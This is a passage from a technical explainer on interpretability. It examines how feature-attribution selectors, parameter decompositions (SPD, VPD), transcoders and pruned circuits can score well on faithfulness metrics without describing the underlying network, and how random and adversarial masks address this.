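The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. When it kept only one candidate at each step, it took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME, with a difference of 0.697.

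Zhou and Shah argue that this is a legitimate way to explain a model. Researchers who believe that these scores measure the quality of an explanation have no reason to prefer an explanation that scores worse, and if they object to the one that scores best, they are really objecting to the score.

Goodhart's law suggests that the search may score well without explaining the model better, and Zhou and Shah test this objection in several ways. The search did reasonably well on other removal scores. It needed to remove 25.2% of the words to change the model's decision, against 28.1% for LIME. However, the sizes of its importance values matched the effects of removing single words less closely than LIME's did (a correlation of 0.438 against 0.527). Zhou and Shah also shuffled the rankings slightly, expecting the score of a ranking that exploited quirks of the model to drop sharply. The search's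 scores fell a little faster than the others but stayed competitive. These checks are only partly reassuring because they all delete words from sentences, and if the model reacts oddly to such fragments, that could distort all the results in the same way.

A more independent check is to plant the answer. Zhou and Shah gave film reviews random labels, then added or changed words to match the labels, so that a model could do well only by using those words. They measured what share of the planted words each method ranked at the top:

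| Planted evidence | Beam search | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, added for both labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| A sentence, added for both labels | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| A sentence, added for one label only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Common words swapped, for both labels | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Common words swapped, for one label only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The search is clearly best in only one row, where deleting the planted sentence makes a text look like an example of the other label, which raises the score the search optimizes. In the other rows, it has a large lead on that score but is no better, and not much worse, at finding the words the model uses. A search over rankings for a fixed model has far less freedom than a selector and predictor that learn together, because the fixed model can't adapt to a code.

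An explanation can still score well without identifying the words the model relied on. Puli and colleagues describe a review that says "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great". A model might correctly base its negative verdict on "not great", yet be more confident in that verdict when given only "terrible". A search for the best sufficiency would then choose "terrible". Adding comprehensiveness helps here, because removing "terrible" from the full review would leave the verdict unchanged.

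Zhou and Shah also point out that, conversely, we can define a score on which any given explanation method is certain to do best, such as closeness to that method's own output. Doing best on a score therefore can't show that an explanation is good unless there is a separate reason to trust the score. They recommend testing whether explanations help people with a practical task, such as noticing that a model relies on a spurious clue, and they cite studies that cast doubt on whether current explanations help.

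## How can a decomposition score perfectly without describing the network?

Training a decomposition leaves even more room for misleading scores than training a selector on input features, because training shapes the parts as well as their importance values. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that almost perfect scores would be trivial to reach by training with the importance values as the mask. They say this warning also applies to rounded masks and holds in practice.

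The paper gives no figures for a decomposition trained this way, so the size of the effect in a full decomposition is unknown. But it explains how the effect could happen and includes a smaller experiment that comes close.

### A lookup table made of weights

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that anyone could invent without looking inside the network. It has one part for each input, which turns that input into the target model's output. Each of these parts has an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on every other. These parts won't add up to the target model's weights, so the decomposition includes one more part that makes up the difference and has an importance of 0 on every input.

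A target model with weights (1, 1) adds its two input numbers. If the data contain only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the correct output is always 1. We can invent part A, with weights (1, 3), for the input (1, 0), and part B, with weights (3, 1), for the input (0, 1). A and B add up to (4, 4), so the remainder R is (−3, −3).

| Parts kept | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part made for that input | 1 | 1 |
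| A, B and R | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 |

The error is zero both when each input's own part runs alone and when all the parts run together. Rounding the importance values changes nothing, because they are already 0 or 1. The penalty on the Delta-component doesn't help either, because R has filled the gap and left the Delta-component at zero.

Yet the 3 in part A has nothing to do with the target model. Any number would work there, because the input (1, 0) multiplies it by 0. The parts (1, k), (j, 1) and (−j, −k) get the same perfect scores for any j and k. If both are 0, the parts describe the target model correctly, with one weight multiplying the first number and the other multiplying the second, but they score no better than if j and k were both 1,000.

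Requiring every set of parts that contains the important ones to reproduce the output does distinguish them. On the input (1, 0), the set of A and B contains the important part, A, but outputs 1 + j. On the input (0, 1), the same set outputs 1 + k. Both outputs are correct only if j and k are 0.

### Combining explanations across inputs

Combining the explanations of the two inputs also means keeping A and B, and the combined model wrongly outputs 4 on both inputs.

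The every-combination criterion prevents this for any pair of inputs. Let S₁ be the important parts for one input and S₂ those for another. The combined explanation keeps every part in either set. Because it contains all of S₁, the criterion already covers it for the first input, so that input's output stays the same. The same holds for the second input, because the combined explanation also contains all of S₂.

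The argument works for any number of inputs, and the errors do not build up. If no permitted removal changes an output by more than 0.01, then combining a thousand explanations doesn't either, because the result is still a permitted removal for each input. But the combined explanation grows with each input that uses different parts. For a varied enough collection of texts, it would include nearly every subcomponent in use, so combining is most useful for related inputs, such as prompts that all require closing a bracket.

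### Why training would favour narrow parts

A real decomposition can't have a separate part for every input, because the training text has far more tokens than there are subcomponents. Testing on new inputs would also expose a plain lookup table. In the example above, the target model outputs 2 for the new input (1, 1), but A and B each output 4.

Training could, however, produce narrow subcomponents that each handle one group of similar inputs, and the penalty on importance values favors this. Suppose a matrix copies its two incoming activations, so (3, 4) comes out as (3, 4). The natural decomposition has one subcomponent that copies the first number and one that copies the second, and both are needed for this input. Now add a subcomponent whose read and write lists are both (0.6, 0.8). It reads 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and writes (3, 4), the full output. This input now needs only one subcomponent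 instead of two, which halves the penalty.

A subcomponent with the lists (0.8, 0.6) does the same for the activations (4, 3), and training could add others for further directions. The selector only has to match the direction of the activations to the right subcomponent, which it can also do for inputs outside the training data. The trick fails when the mask keeps subcomponents made for other directions. If the mask for (3, 4) also keeps the subcomponent made for (4, 3), the output is about (6.8, 6.9), which is far too large.

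*Feature splitting* is the replacement of one broad part by several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for it by comparing small decompositions with ones that had eight times the capacity. For per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of the pieces in the small decomposition had more than one close match in the large one, compared with only 2.7% for VPD. The comparison probably favors VPD, because subcomponents from different VPD runs rarely match closely anyway.

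Training could also produce a code like the ones L2X learned, with the subcomponents adapting to the selector's choices as L2X's predictor does. VPD's selector receives activations from every layer, so it could compute much of what the target model is about to predict. If several thousand subcomponents each pushed the output towards a different common word, the selector would only have to switch on the one for the predicted word. This case is hypothetical, but the error measured with the importance values as the mask would not reveal it.

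### A prediction from six subcomponents

In the closest experiment that Bushnaq and colleagues report, they froze the subcomponents of the finished decomposition and trained only the importance values. In the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, they searched for a small set that still gave "her" a high probability. One search used the importance values as the mask, and another used random and adversarial masks.

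| Masks used in the search | Subcomponents kept | "her", importance values as the mask | "her", random masks | "her", adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance values | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents predict the right word, "her", more confidently than the whole model does, so they look like an excellent explanation if we consider only the importance values. But the prediction disappears when an optimiser sets how much of the other subcomponents to restore. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six can produce "her" but can't suppress the parts of the network that promote other words.

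The difference between 6 and 150 subcomponents is partly due to the penalty on importance, which was about eleven times as strong in the search that found six (1.0 against 0.09). Both searches also rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a close match with the target model. The rise in that probability from 0.586 to 0.895 would have increased a reconstruction error.

In a second case, the two searches had closer penalties. The prompt opens an angle bracket, lists u and v, and needs a closing bracket. The search that used the importance values as the mask had a penalty twice as strong as the search with random and adversarial masks, and it kept 14 subcomponents compared with 158. Those 14 predicted the closing bracket correctly but failed completely under adversarial masks.

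The larger set for this prompt also shows what the weaker test can miss. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed a group of attention subcomponents in the second layer from the intact target model, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same group from the set of 158, the probability stayed at about 1.000 with the importance values as the mask, as if the group didn't matter, but fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks.

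In the princess example, the six subcomponents are almost exactly the ones with the most influence in the two main pathways of the larger set. One pathway carries the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Removing one of the six from the intact model changes its top prediction to "his". The six also produce "her" if "princess" is replaced with "lady". They are therefore an incomplete explanation, and the mistake is to treat everything else as unimportant. Because the subcomponents were frozen, the search could only omit parts of the computation, whereas full training on the same score could also create new ones.

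Even the larger sets may not be safe to combine. The search with random and adversarial masks kept 160 subcomponents for "The prince lost his crown", and 95 of them also appear in the set for the princess, so the two sets together contain 215. Adversarial masks still lower the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443 and that of "his" from 0.512 to 0.383, so the combined set is not guaranteed to preserve either prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations this way.

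### Replacement layers that compensate for each other

Transcoders have more freedom than subcomponents, because their parts don't have to add up to the target model's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether this freedom matters by using transcoders to replace all four of the target model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately. They trained the transcoders *end to end*, meaning the loss compared only the final output with the target model's.

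They used two settings. With *clean inputs*, each transcoder reads the activations that the intact target model has at that point. With *error-propagating* inputs, it reads activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. A transcoder that had learned exactly what its layer does would perform about equally well in both settings. The table gives the rise in cross-entropy over the target model:

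| Method and training | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with error-propagating inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with error-propagating inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the failures to compensation, in which a later transcoder learns to correct for an earlier one's errors. Suppose a layer should double its input, and the transcoder before it outputs 8 where the target model has 10. If the later transcoder trains on the 8, it can learn to multiply by 2.5, which gives the correct 20. But given the original 10, it outputs 25 instead of 20.

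Unfamiliar inputs may explain some of the damage, since training with clean inputs did not expose the transcoders to errors. But transcoders trained one layer at a time were not exposed to errors either, and cross-entropy rose by only 0.56 to 0.99 when the researchers inserted all four together. Much of the larger rise therefore seems to come from training the transcoders jointly.

Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the best transcoders beat VPD in the setting those transcoders were trained in. With clean inputs and 16 active entries per layer, transcoders trained in that setting raised the cross-entropy by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. They expect a faithful method to do worse here, because a method that can compensate for a particular pattern of errors will do better when that pattern occurs. This is reasonable, but VPD's stability across settings is weaker evidence of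 faithfulness than it looks. As they point out, VPD trains on random subsets of masked matrices, which include cases resembling both settings. The comparison has no transcoders trained on a mixture of settings, and these might have been just as stable.

Training on the final output also made the transcoders less consistent from run to run. For per-layer transcoders, the average similarity between runs fell from 0.81 when they were trained separately to 0.44 when they were trained end to end. For cross-layer transcoders, whose entries can write to several later layers, it fell from 0.61 to 0.35. So the final output appears to constrain the parts much less than the intermediate activations do.

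Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps. If one layer maps Lyon to France and a later layer maps France to its capital, Paris, an entry that responds to "Lyon" could write "Paris" directly into the later layer. The answer would be right, but the explanation would omit the step through France. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small model of logical operations whose true circuits are known. The transcoders can rewrite multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits while matching the model's behaviour. A forum version of the work also presents evidence of this in real language models.

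### Circuits found by training a mask

Many methods for finding circuits train a mask over a network's existing units or connections. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. A *differentiable* mask can take values between 0 and 1, so training can adjust it gradually. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues also treat circuit discovery as an optimisation problem because, they argue, earlier automated methods rely on slow searches or inaccurate approximations.

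Bushnaq and colleagues object that methods like differentiable masking use the learned mask itself to remove components. They think the resulting circuits are very unlikely to survive adversarial masks, but they didn't test those circuits. De Cao and colleagues' masks also have to work for a set of inputs, which leaves less room to exploit a single prompt than there was in the search that found six subcomponents.

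The same defence applies to OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The researchers trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, then pruned the models to isolate the part responsible for a task. Their summary stresses that the circuits are global, not specific to one input, and that the explanations go down to individual neurons and attention channels.

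*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tests circuits of this kind. Its author trained small two-layer models on simple stories and largely reproduced the original finding. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary models did at the same error, and the circuits looked easy to understand. Further tests gave several reasons to doubt that the circuits describe the models.

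One test used a nonsensical task. After a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to produce "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes (single units such as neurons) that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary version of the task, with "she" and "he" as the answers, needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed more, but 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour the model had no reason to learn.

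Choosing what to remove can evidently create a behaviour as well as isolate one. Even in a network of 1,000 nodes, there are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30. The post also cites earlier experiments in which masking alone, applied to networks with random weights, produced good results on vision tasks. In a reply to the post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition suggests that this happens because a method that removes many nodes at once can remove important ones whose effects cancel in a way that gives the desired answer.

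In another test, the circuit for the ordinary pronoun task used a single attention head. This head attended mainly to the name in the original model but equally to every word in the pruned model. It still worked there because the remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. The circuit therefore left out how the original model finds the name. Some nodes also changed roles. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the original model its activity at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question.

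The clearest test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. Pruning used only prompts with one male and one female name, where picking the first name's gender gives the same answer as picking the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it can't have relied mainly on the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required error, but many of these produced circuits that almost always predicted the wrong pronoun on same-gender prompts.

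*Layer normalisation*, which rescales activations to a standard size, causes a further problem. Suppose the activations have a size of 10, with 5 units pointing towards the correct word. Rescaling them to size 1 leaves 0.5 units. If pruning shrinks the activations to size 1, with 0.5 units still pointing that way, the result after rescaling is the same. A circuit with a tenth of the original contribution can therefore have the same effect on the output.

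One attempt to prevent this used the scaling factors from the original model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same error. They also generalised better to names of the same gender in one model but worse in another, so it remains unclear whether this correction solves the problem.

Part of the problem may come from how the author pruned. The OpenAI researchers replaced removed activations with averages, whereas the author used zeros because they gave smaller circuits, and later wrote that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuits would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she". In another reply, apparently one of the OpenAI researchers wrote that averages generally gave smaller circuits than zeros in their experiments, and that the evidence of changed roles was very clear.

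The post attributes the problem to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse weights make a model easier to understand. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* examines that question without isolating a circuit for one task. It uses a language model to test automatically whether individual weights can be understood across all the training data. This addresses cases where a part behaves differently on the prompts used for pruning than on other text.

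## Do random masks stop the gaming?

The codes in the last two sections work because the selector decides exactly which parts to keep. A mask drawn at random can't carry a code, because it doesn't depend on the input. For input features, researchers train the predictor on random masks so it can't learn the selector's code. For weights, they randomise how much of each unimportant subcomponent stays in the model.

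### EVAL-X

EVAL-X is the separate network that Jethani and colleagues used to expose L2X's one-pixel explanations. During its training, each feature of an input has a 50% chance of disappearing behind a placeholder, and the network has to predict the label y from the rest. Training maximises the average of

ln q(y | visible features)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With D features there are 2ᴰ possible sets of visible features, all equally likely, so this average splits into a separate average for each set. Because the masks don't depend on the input or the label, the fact that a feature is missing says nothing about the answer. Each separate average is then highest when q equals the true probability of the label given the visible values. A perfect EVAL-X therefore measures what the visible features themselves reveal.

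In the XOR code, the selector shows bit 1 when the label is 0 and bit 2 when it is 1. The label is determined by bits 9 and 10, which don't depend on bit 1, so inputs whose bit 1 is 0 are split evenly between the two labels. A perfect EVAL-X that receives bit 1 with the value 0 therefore gives each label a probability of 0.5, and the same happens for bit 2. Its accuracy is 50%, compared with 100% for the predictor that trained with the selector. If the explanation shows bits 9 and 10 together, EVAL-X is right every time.

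A real network only approximates these probabilities. Jethani and colleagues tested the approximation on their three artificial data sets, which have eleven features each. They trained a separate network for each of the 2,048 possible sets of visible features and compared the resulting AUROCs with EVAL-X's. The *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. EVAL-X's values were too low by up to 0.027 on one data set and by at most 0.005 on the other two. It ranked the explanation methods in almost the same order as the separate networks did, but L2X and INVASE swapped places on the first data set.

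This is reassuring for eleven features, but it doesn't settle the earlier doubt about how well EVAL-X works on very sparse images. Random masks keep an average of 392 of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels, with a standard deviation of 14, so training almost never includes an image with only a few visible pixels.

### REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues also used a predictor of this kind to train a selector. In their method, REAL-X, the predictor trains only on random masks, exactly as EVAL-X does. The selector trains to maximise

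ln q(y | selected features) − λ × (number of selected features)

where q now comes from that predictor and λ sets the penalty. The predictor never adjusts to the selector's choices. Training it to completion first, before the selector, gave similar results.

In the ten-bit example, selecting nothing gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, so the objective is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Selecting bit 1 as a code leaves the probability at 0.5 and adds a penalty of λ, so the objective falls to −0.69 − λ. Selecting bits 9 and 10 raises the probability to 1 and gives −2λ, which is the best option if λ is below about 0.35. With joint training, the one-bit code would give −λ, which is higher than the honest explanation's −2λ for any positive λ.

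Jethani and colleagues built a control called BASE-X to check that the predictor's training accounts for the difference in results. It uses the same optimiser and penalty as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor jointly. The table shows results on the three artificial data sets, where the eleventh feature determines which of the others matter. Each range covers all three.

| Method | Inputs for which it selected the eleventh number | Share of relevant features selected | Share of selected features that were irrelevant |
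|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 93.5–98.4% | 2.6–10.7% |
| BASE-X | 24.5–35.0% | 75.6–84.7% | 1.1–1.6% |
| INVASE | 37.6–47.2% | 80.4–86.3% | 1.1–3.1% |
| L2X | 24.3–61.5% | 78.5–81.1% | 19.0–22.0% |

REAL-X always selects the eleventh number because its predictor can't infer the number's sign from the choice of the other features. The tradeoff is that REAL-X selects more irrelevant features than BASE-X and INVASE do.

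On handwritten digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate with its own predictor and 86.7% accurate under EVAL-X. BASE-X fell from 92.8% to 56.9%, and it apparently signalled some 1s and 7s by selecting only a few pixels or none. On the chest X-rays, the three jointly trained methods scored between 51.7% and 54.0% under EVAL-X, and REAL-X did better.

These comparisons favour REAL-X in two ways. First, its selector was trained against a predictor with the same objective as EVAL-X, so a high EVAL-X score partly reflects what the selector was trained to do. Second, Jethani and colleagues chose the settings for each method that used the fewest features while keeping its own predictor's accuracy within 5% of that of a network given the whole input. This rule favours selectors that encode the label in their choice of features, because they can keep accuracy high with very few. L2X could have selected up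 to 200 pixels per digit, but it was set to select just one because that was enough for its code.

The radiologists, whose judgement doesn't depend on EVAL-X, gave REAL-X's explanations an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X. They judged whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis, not whether the model used them, but they would rank a pure code badly.

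### Can an explanation still fool EVAL-X?

REAL-X lost seven points on the digits even though its predictor and EVAL-X were trained on the same kind of masks. Two networks trained this way make different mistakes, and a selector trained against one of them can presumably exploit that network's mistakes. Hsia and colleagues deliberately exploited EVAL-X, using film reviews and a classifier with 92.5% accuracy.

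Their first method looks at the classifier only to learn its verdict. For every word in the training reviews, it calculates how often the word appears in positive reviews and how often in negative ones. If the verdict on a new review is positive, the explanation consists of the words in that review with the highest ratio of positive to negative frequency. If the verdict is negative, it uses the opposite ratio. EVAL-X's accuracy on these explanations was:

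| Words shown | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

Jethani and colleagues treat a sharp fall from the classifier's own accuracy as the sign of encoding, and Hsia and colleagues took this to mean a fall of 10%. By that standard, EVAL-X failed to flag the explanations once they contained ten words.

The second method uses EVAL-X itself to choose the explanation. Anyone with a copy of the network can try the words of a review one at a time and show a word for which EVAL-X predicts the same label as the classifier. EVAL-X's accuracy then matches the classifier's exactly. Without a copy, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X from different random starting numbers and chose words by majority vote. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.0% on explanations of 50 words and 91.0% on explanations of 100 words.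 A single imitation gave less consistent results.

The second method with a copy of EVAL-X exploits one network's quirks, but the first would work even if EVAL-X were perfect. Suppose each input has ten bits, and each bit independently equals the label 60% of the time. A selector that knows the label shows the first bit that matches it. A perfect EVAL-X predicts that the label equals the bit it receives, which is right unless none of the ten bits match. The chance of that is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. The explanation therefore scores 99.99% because the selector used the label to choose the bit, whereas a bit chosen in advance would predict the label only 60% of the time.

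The problem is partly the use of accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct whether the correct label gets a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. EVAL-X still gives that label only about 0.6, so the average of ln q, which REAL-X trains on, would be close to ln 0.6 and show how weak the evidence is. The AUROC, which Hsia and colleagues also used, has the same weakness as accuracy because it depends only on the order of the probabilities.

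In defence of EVAL-X, words such as "superb" are evidence that a review is positive, so these explanations are much more informative than a single pixel that stands for a digit. But they would be the same for any two classifiers that gave the same verdicts, even if the classifiers worked differently. A good EVAL-X score can therefore show that the selected words support the verdict, but not that the classifier relied on them. STRIPE-X, the score that subtracts the information carried by the selection, should penalise the matching-bit code, where the selection carries most of the answer.

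### Random masks for weights

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) doesn't need a separate predictor, because the target model's own output is the reference. Its loss is the average error under random masks:

(1/S) × Σ D(masked output, target output)

summed over S random draws, where D is an error measure such as mean squared error. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw per step was enough.

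The two-input example shows why this is harder to game. On the input (1, 0), part A has an importance of 1, and part B and the remainder R have an importance of 0. With the importance values as the mask, the error is zero. Under random masks, A still contributes 1, but a random fraction r₂ of B and a random fraction r₃ of R also remain:

output = 1 + 3r₂ − 3r₃

The correct output is 1, so the squared error is 9(r₂ − r₃)². When r₂ and r₃ are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, (r₂ − r₃)² averages 1/6, so the mean squared error is 1.5. The worst permitted masks keep all of B and none of R, or the reverse, and give a squared error of 9.

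If we replace the arbitrary 3s with j and k, as before, the average error is j²/6 on the first input and k²/6 on the second. Training on random masks therefore pushes j and k towards 0, which gives the correct decomposition. Training could also remove the error by rating every part as important, but the importance penalty would then be three times as high.

Random masks also disrupt the hypothetical code in which the selector switches on a subcomponent that pushes the output towards the predicted word. Suppose 2,400 other words have such a subcomponent, each with an importance of 0. A random mask leaves all of them partly on, and the strongest typically keeps more than 99.9% of its push, so the signalled word hardly stands out. Giving each word 16 subcomponents with independent masks can restore the code. The signalled word then gets its full push, while the other words get about half on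 average and the strongest of them gets roughly three quarters. This makes the penalty 16 times larger, but 16 subcomponents is still few compared with the 205 that VPD keeps at a typical position. The example shows that a code can survive averaging over random masks, though it ignores the requirement that everything add up to the target model's weights, which would make such a code harder to build.

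### Masking one layer, or several

The loss is noisy when every subcomponent in the network has a random strength, so SPD adds a second version that masks one layer at a time. This version leaves the other layers intact and still compares the final outputs. If the subcomponents add up to the original weights, leaving a layer intact is the same as setting all its r values to 1. The second loss therefore tests a subset of the permitted masks and shouldn't much change which decomposition is best.

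The layer-by-layer version takes a lot of compute for a large model because it needs a separate run for every matrix. VPD replaces both versions with one. For each position in a text, it picks a random number from 1 to 24, chooses that many of the 24 matrices, and masks only those. On average, one position in 24 has a single matrix masked, and one in 24 has all of them masked. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, this takes no more compute than masking all the matrices at once and covers a greater variety of removals than the layer-by-layer loss.

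### SPD on toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks in which they mostly knew what the parts should be. In the simplest network, the first matrix has one column of weights for each input feature, and SPD should find one subcomponent per column. Each recovered column should have a cosine similarity of 1 with the true column, meaning that they point in the same direction, and a size ratio (its length divided by the true length) of 1.

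| Target model | Cosine similarity | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, with a copying matrix | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions, with a copying matrix | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD, the earlier method, had a size ratio of about 0.9 on the first two networks, so its parts were too small.

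The copying matrix in the last two rows passes its activations on unchanged, and training could split it into many narrow subcomponents. In the smaller network, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the two-dimensional copying matrix but used only two, the minimum needed to form it. In the larger network it used ten, again the minimum. This is direct evidence that random masks can prevent the splitting that the importance penalty encourages. APD failed to find the correct parts in these networks.

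A harder network had 50 neurons and took 100 inputs, and it had to add to each input a simple function of that input. SPD divided the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per input. It divided the matrix leading out of them into 50 subcomponents, which were nearly always important together and so appear to form a single mechanism. APD had divided the second matrix into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong, but they had not known the correct answer for this matrix beforehand, so they relied partly on SPD's result to decide what counted as correct.

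Versions with the neurons spread over two and three layers gave similar results, which matters because APD had struggled with more than two layers. In the two-layer version, the subcomponents' effects were slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why.

The results depend on the strength of the importance penalty. In the 50-neuron network, a weak penalty left several subcomponents important for the same input. A strong penalty split the second matrix into roughly one subcomponent per input and pushed importance values far below 1, which raised the reconstruction error. The later VPD paper attributes much of this excess splitting to a programming choice in SPD that allowed mask values slightly below 0. Changing that choice removed most of the excess splitting.

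### What an average hides

SPD samples masks at random so that every combination of removals has some chance of being tested. If the average error over all permitted masks were exactly zero, no permitted mask could have any error. But training never gets the average to exactly zero, and the average can be small even when some masks produce very large errors.

Suppose 200 subcomponents, all with an importance of 0, form 100 cancelling pairs. In each pair, one subcomponent adds 0.1 to the output and the other subtracts 0.1. A random mask changes the output by 0.1 × (r − r′) for each pair, where r and r′ are the fractions kept. The mean squared error per pair is 0.01/6. Errors from different pairs are as likely to offset as to reinforce each other, so the mean squared errors add up to 100 × 0.01/6, or about 0.17. The worst permitted mask keeps every subcomponent that adds and removes every one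 that subtracts. This shifts the output by 100 × 0.1 = 10, which gives a squared error of 100.

The gap widens as the same total divides into more pairs:

| Cancelling pairs | Size of each contribution | Mean squared error, random masks | Squared error, worst mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16.7 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0017 | 100 |

For n pairs, the worst squared error is 6n times the average. Drawing more random masks doesn't help much, because they rarely produce large errors. With 100 pairs, a typical draw shifts the output by about 0.4, and the probability of a shift of 5 or more is below one in ten billion.

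Training on random masks creates little incentive to remove such pairs. If the penalty is 0.002 for each unit of importance, rating all 200 subcomponents as fully important would add 0.4 to the loss and remove only 0.17. The loss is lower if the selector rates them at 0, even with the small average error that remains.

### From toy models to a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues report that the random loss was enough for many toy models, but that they ran into several problems with it on larger ones, including language models. They conclude that they had underestimated the importance of the worst masks. When they trained decompositions without an adversary, an optimiser could find permitted masks with a "worse-than-random" reconstruction error.

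They also trained a second decomposition of their language model without the adversarial loss, keeping all other settings the same. Its cross-entropy was much worse than that of the decomposition trained with the adversarial loss when r was small, meaning that the mask removed most of every unimportant subcomponent. This is a single comparison, but it shows that the weakness of training on random masks alone isn't limited to rare, finely tuned masks. It also appears when everything unimportant is removed, which is the most obvious way to test an explanation.

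The size of the model helps explain why. In a toy model with four unimportant subcomponents, all four r values fall below 0.1 once in 10,000 draws, so a long training run includes masks that remove nearly everything unimportant. In a language model with thousands of unimportant subcomponents, such masks practically never occur. Masking fewer matrices at a time doesn't solve this, because each matrix still has hundreds of subcomponents and the rest of the model stays intact.

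Even a decomposition trained with an adversary scores better under random masks than under adversarial ones. In VPD's final evaluation, the KL divergence from the target model was 0.93 with adversarial masks, compared with the 0.24 already reported for random masks on some of the matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the random loss harder to cheat than a loss that uses the importance values as the mask, but easier to cheat than the adversarial loss.

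Even so, they give the random and adversarial losses equal weight in training. The random loss mainly keeps training from stalling early on. It also stops the decomposition from improving on the worst masks while getting worse on ordinary ones.

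## What do adversarially chosen masks add, and how strong should the adversary be?

VPD searches for the damaging masks that random draws miss. An *adversary*, which here is just an optimiser, adjusts the fractions r to make the masked output as different as possible from the target model's output, while training changes the subcomponents and the selector to keep that difference small. In symbols, Bushnaq and colleagues look for the

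minimum, over subcomponents and selectors, of the maximum, over r, of D(target output, masked output)

where D is the KL divergence, averaged over a *batch* (the group of texts that one training step uses). This is called a *minimax* problem.

The adversarial loss changes which errors are worth fixing in training. The 100 cancelling pairs in the last section added only 0.17 to the random loss, less than the penalty for rating them as important. Under the worst mask, the same pairs give an error of 100, far more than the penalty.

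### How the adversary works

The adversary changes r and leaves the importance values alone, so every mask it tries is a permitted one. It also controls the mask on the Delta-component. Each update has two steps:

1. Calculate how the error would change if each r rose slightly, and move every r in the direction that increases the error.
2. Set any r that has fallen below 0 back to 0, and any r that has risen above 1 back to 1.

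This procedure is *projected gradient ascent*, and the second step is called clamping.

We can follow it in the earlier example, where three subcomponents contribute 4, 1 and −0.5 to a target output of 4.5, and the selector rates them 1, 0.2 and 0. The adversary can't alter the first. With r₂ and r₃ for the other two, the masked output differs from the target by −0.3 + 0.8r₂ − 0.5r₃. If both start at 0.5 and each moves by the gradient of the squared error, the search goes as follows:

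| Updates | r₂ | r₃ | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.35 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 4.08 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0 (clamped from −0.41) | 1 (clamped from 1.07) | 3.70 | 0.64 |

Two updates are enough to find the worst permitted mask. But if the search starts at r₂ = 0.8 and r₃ = 0.2 instead, the output is 4.74, which is already too high, so the adversary pushes it higher. After one update, the search reaches r₂ = 1 and r₃ = 0, where the output is 5.0 and the squared error is 0.25. It stays at this *local maximum* because any small permitted change would reduce the error, even though a mask farther away gives a larger error.

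A search like this therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst error. Any large error it finds is real, but if it finds only small errors, either the decomposition is robust or the search was poor.

### Masks that persist during training

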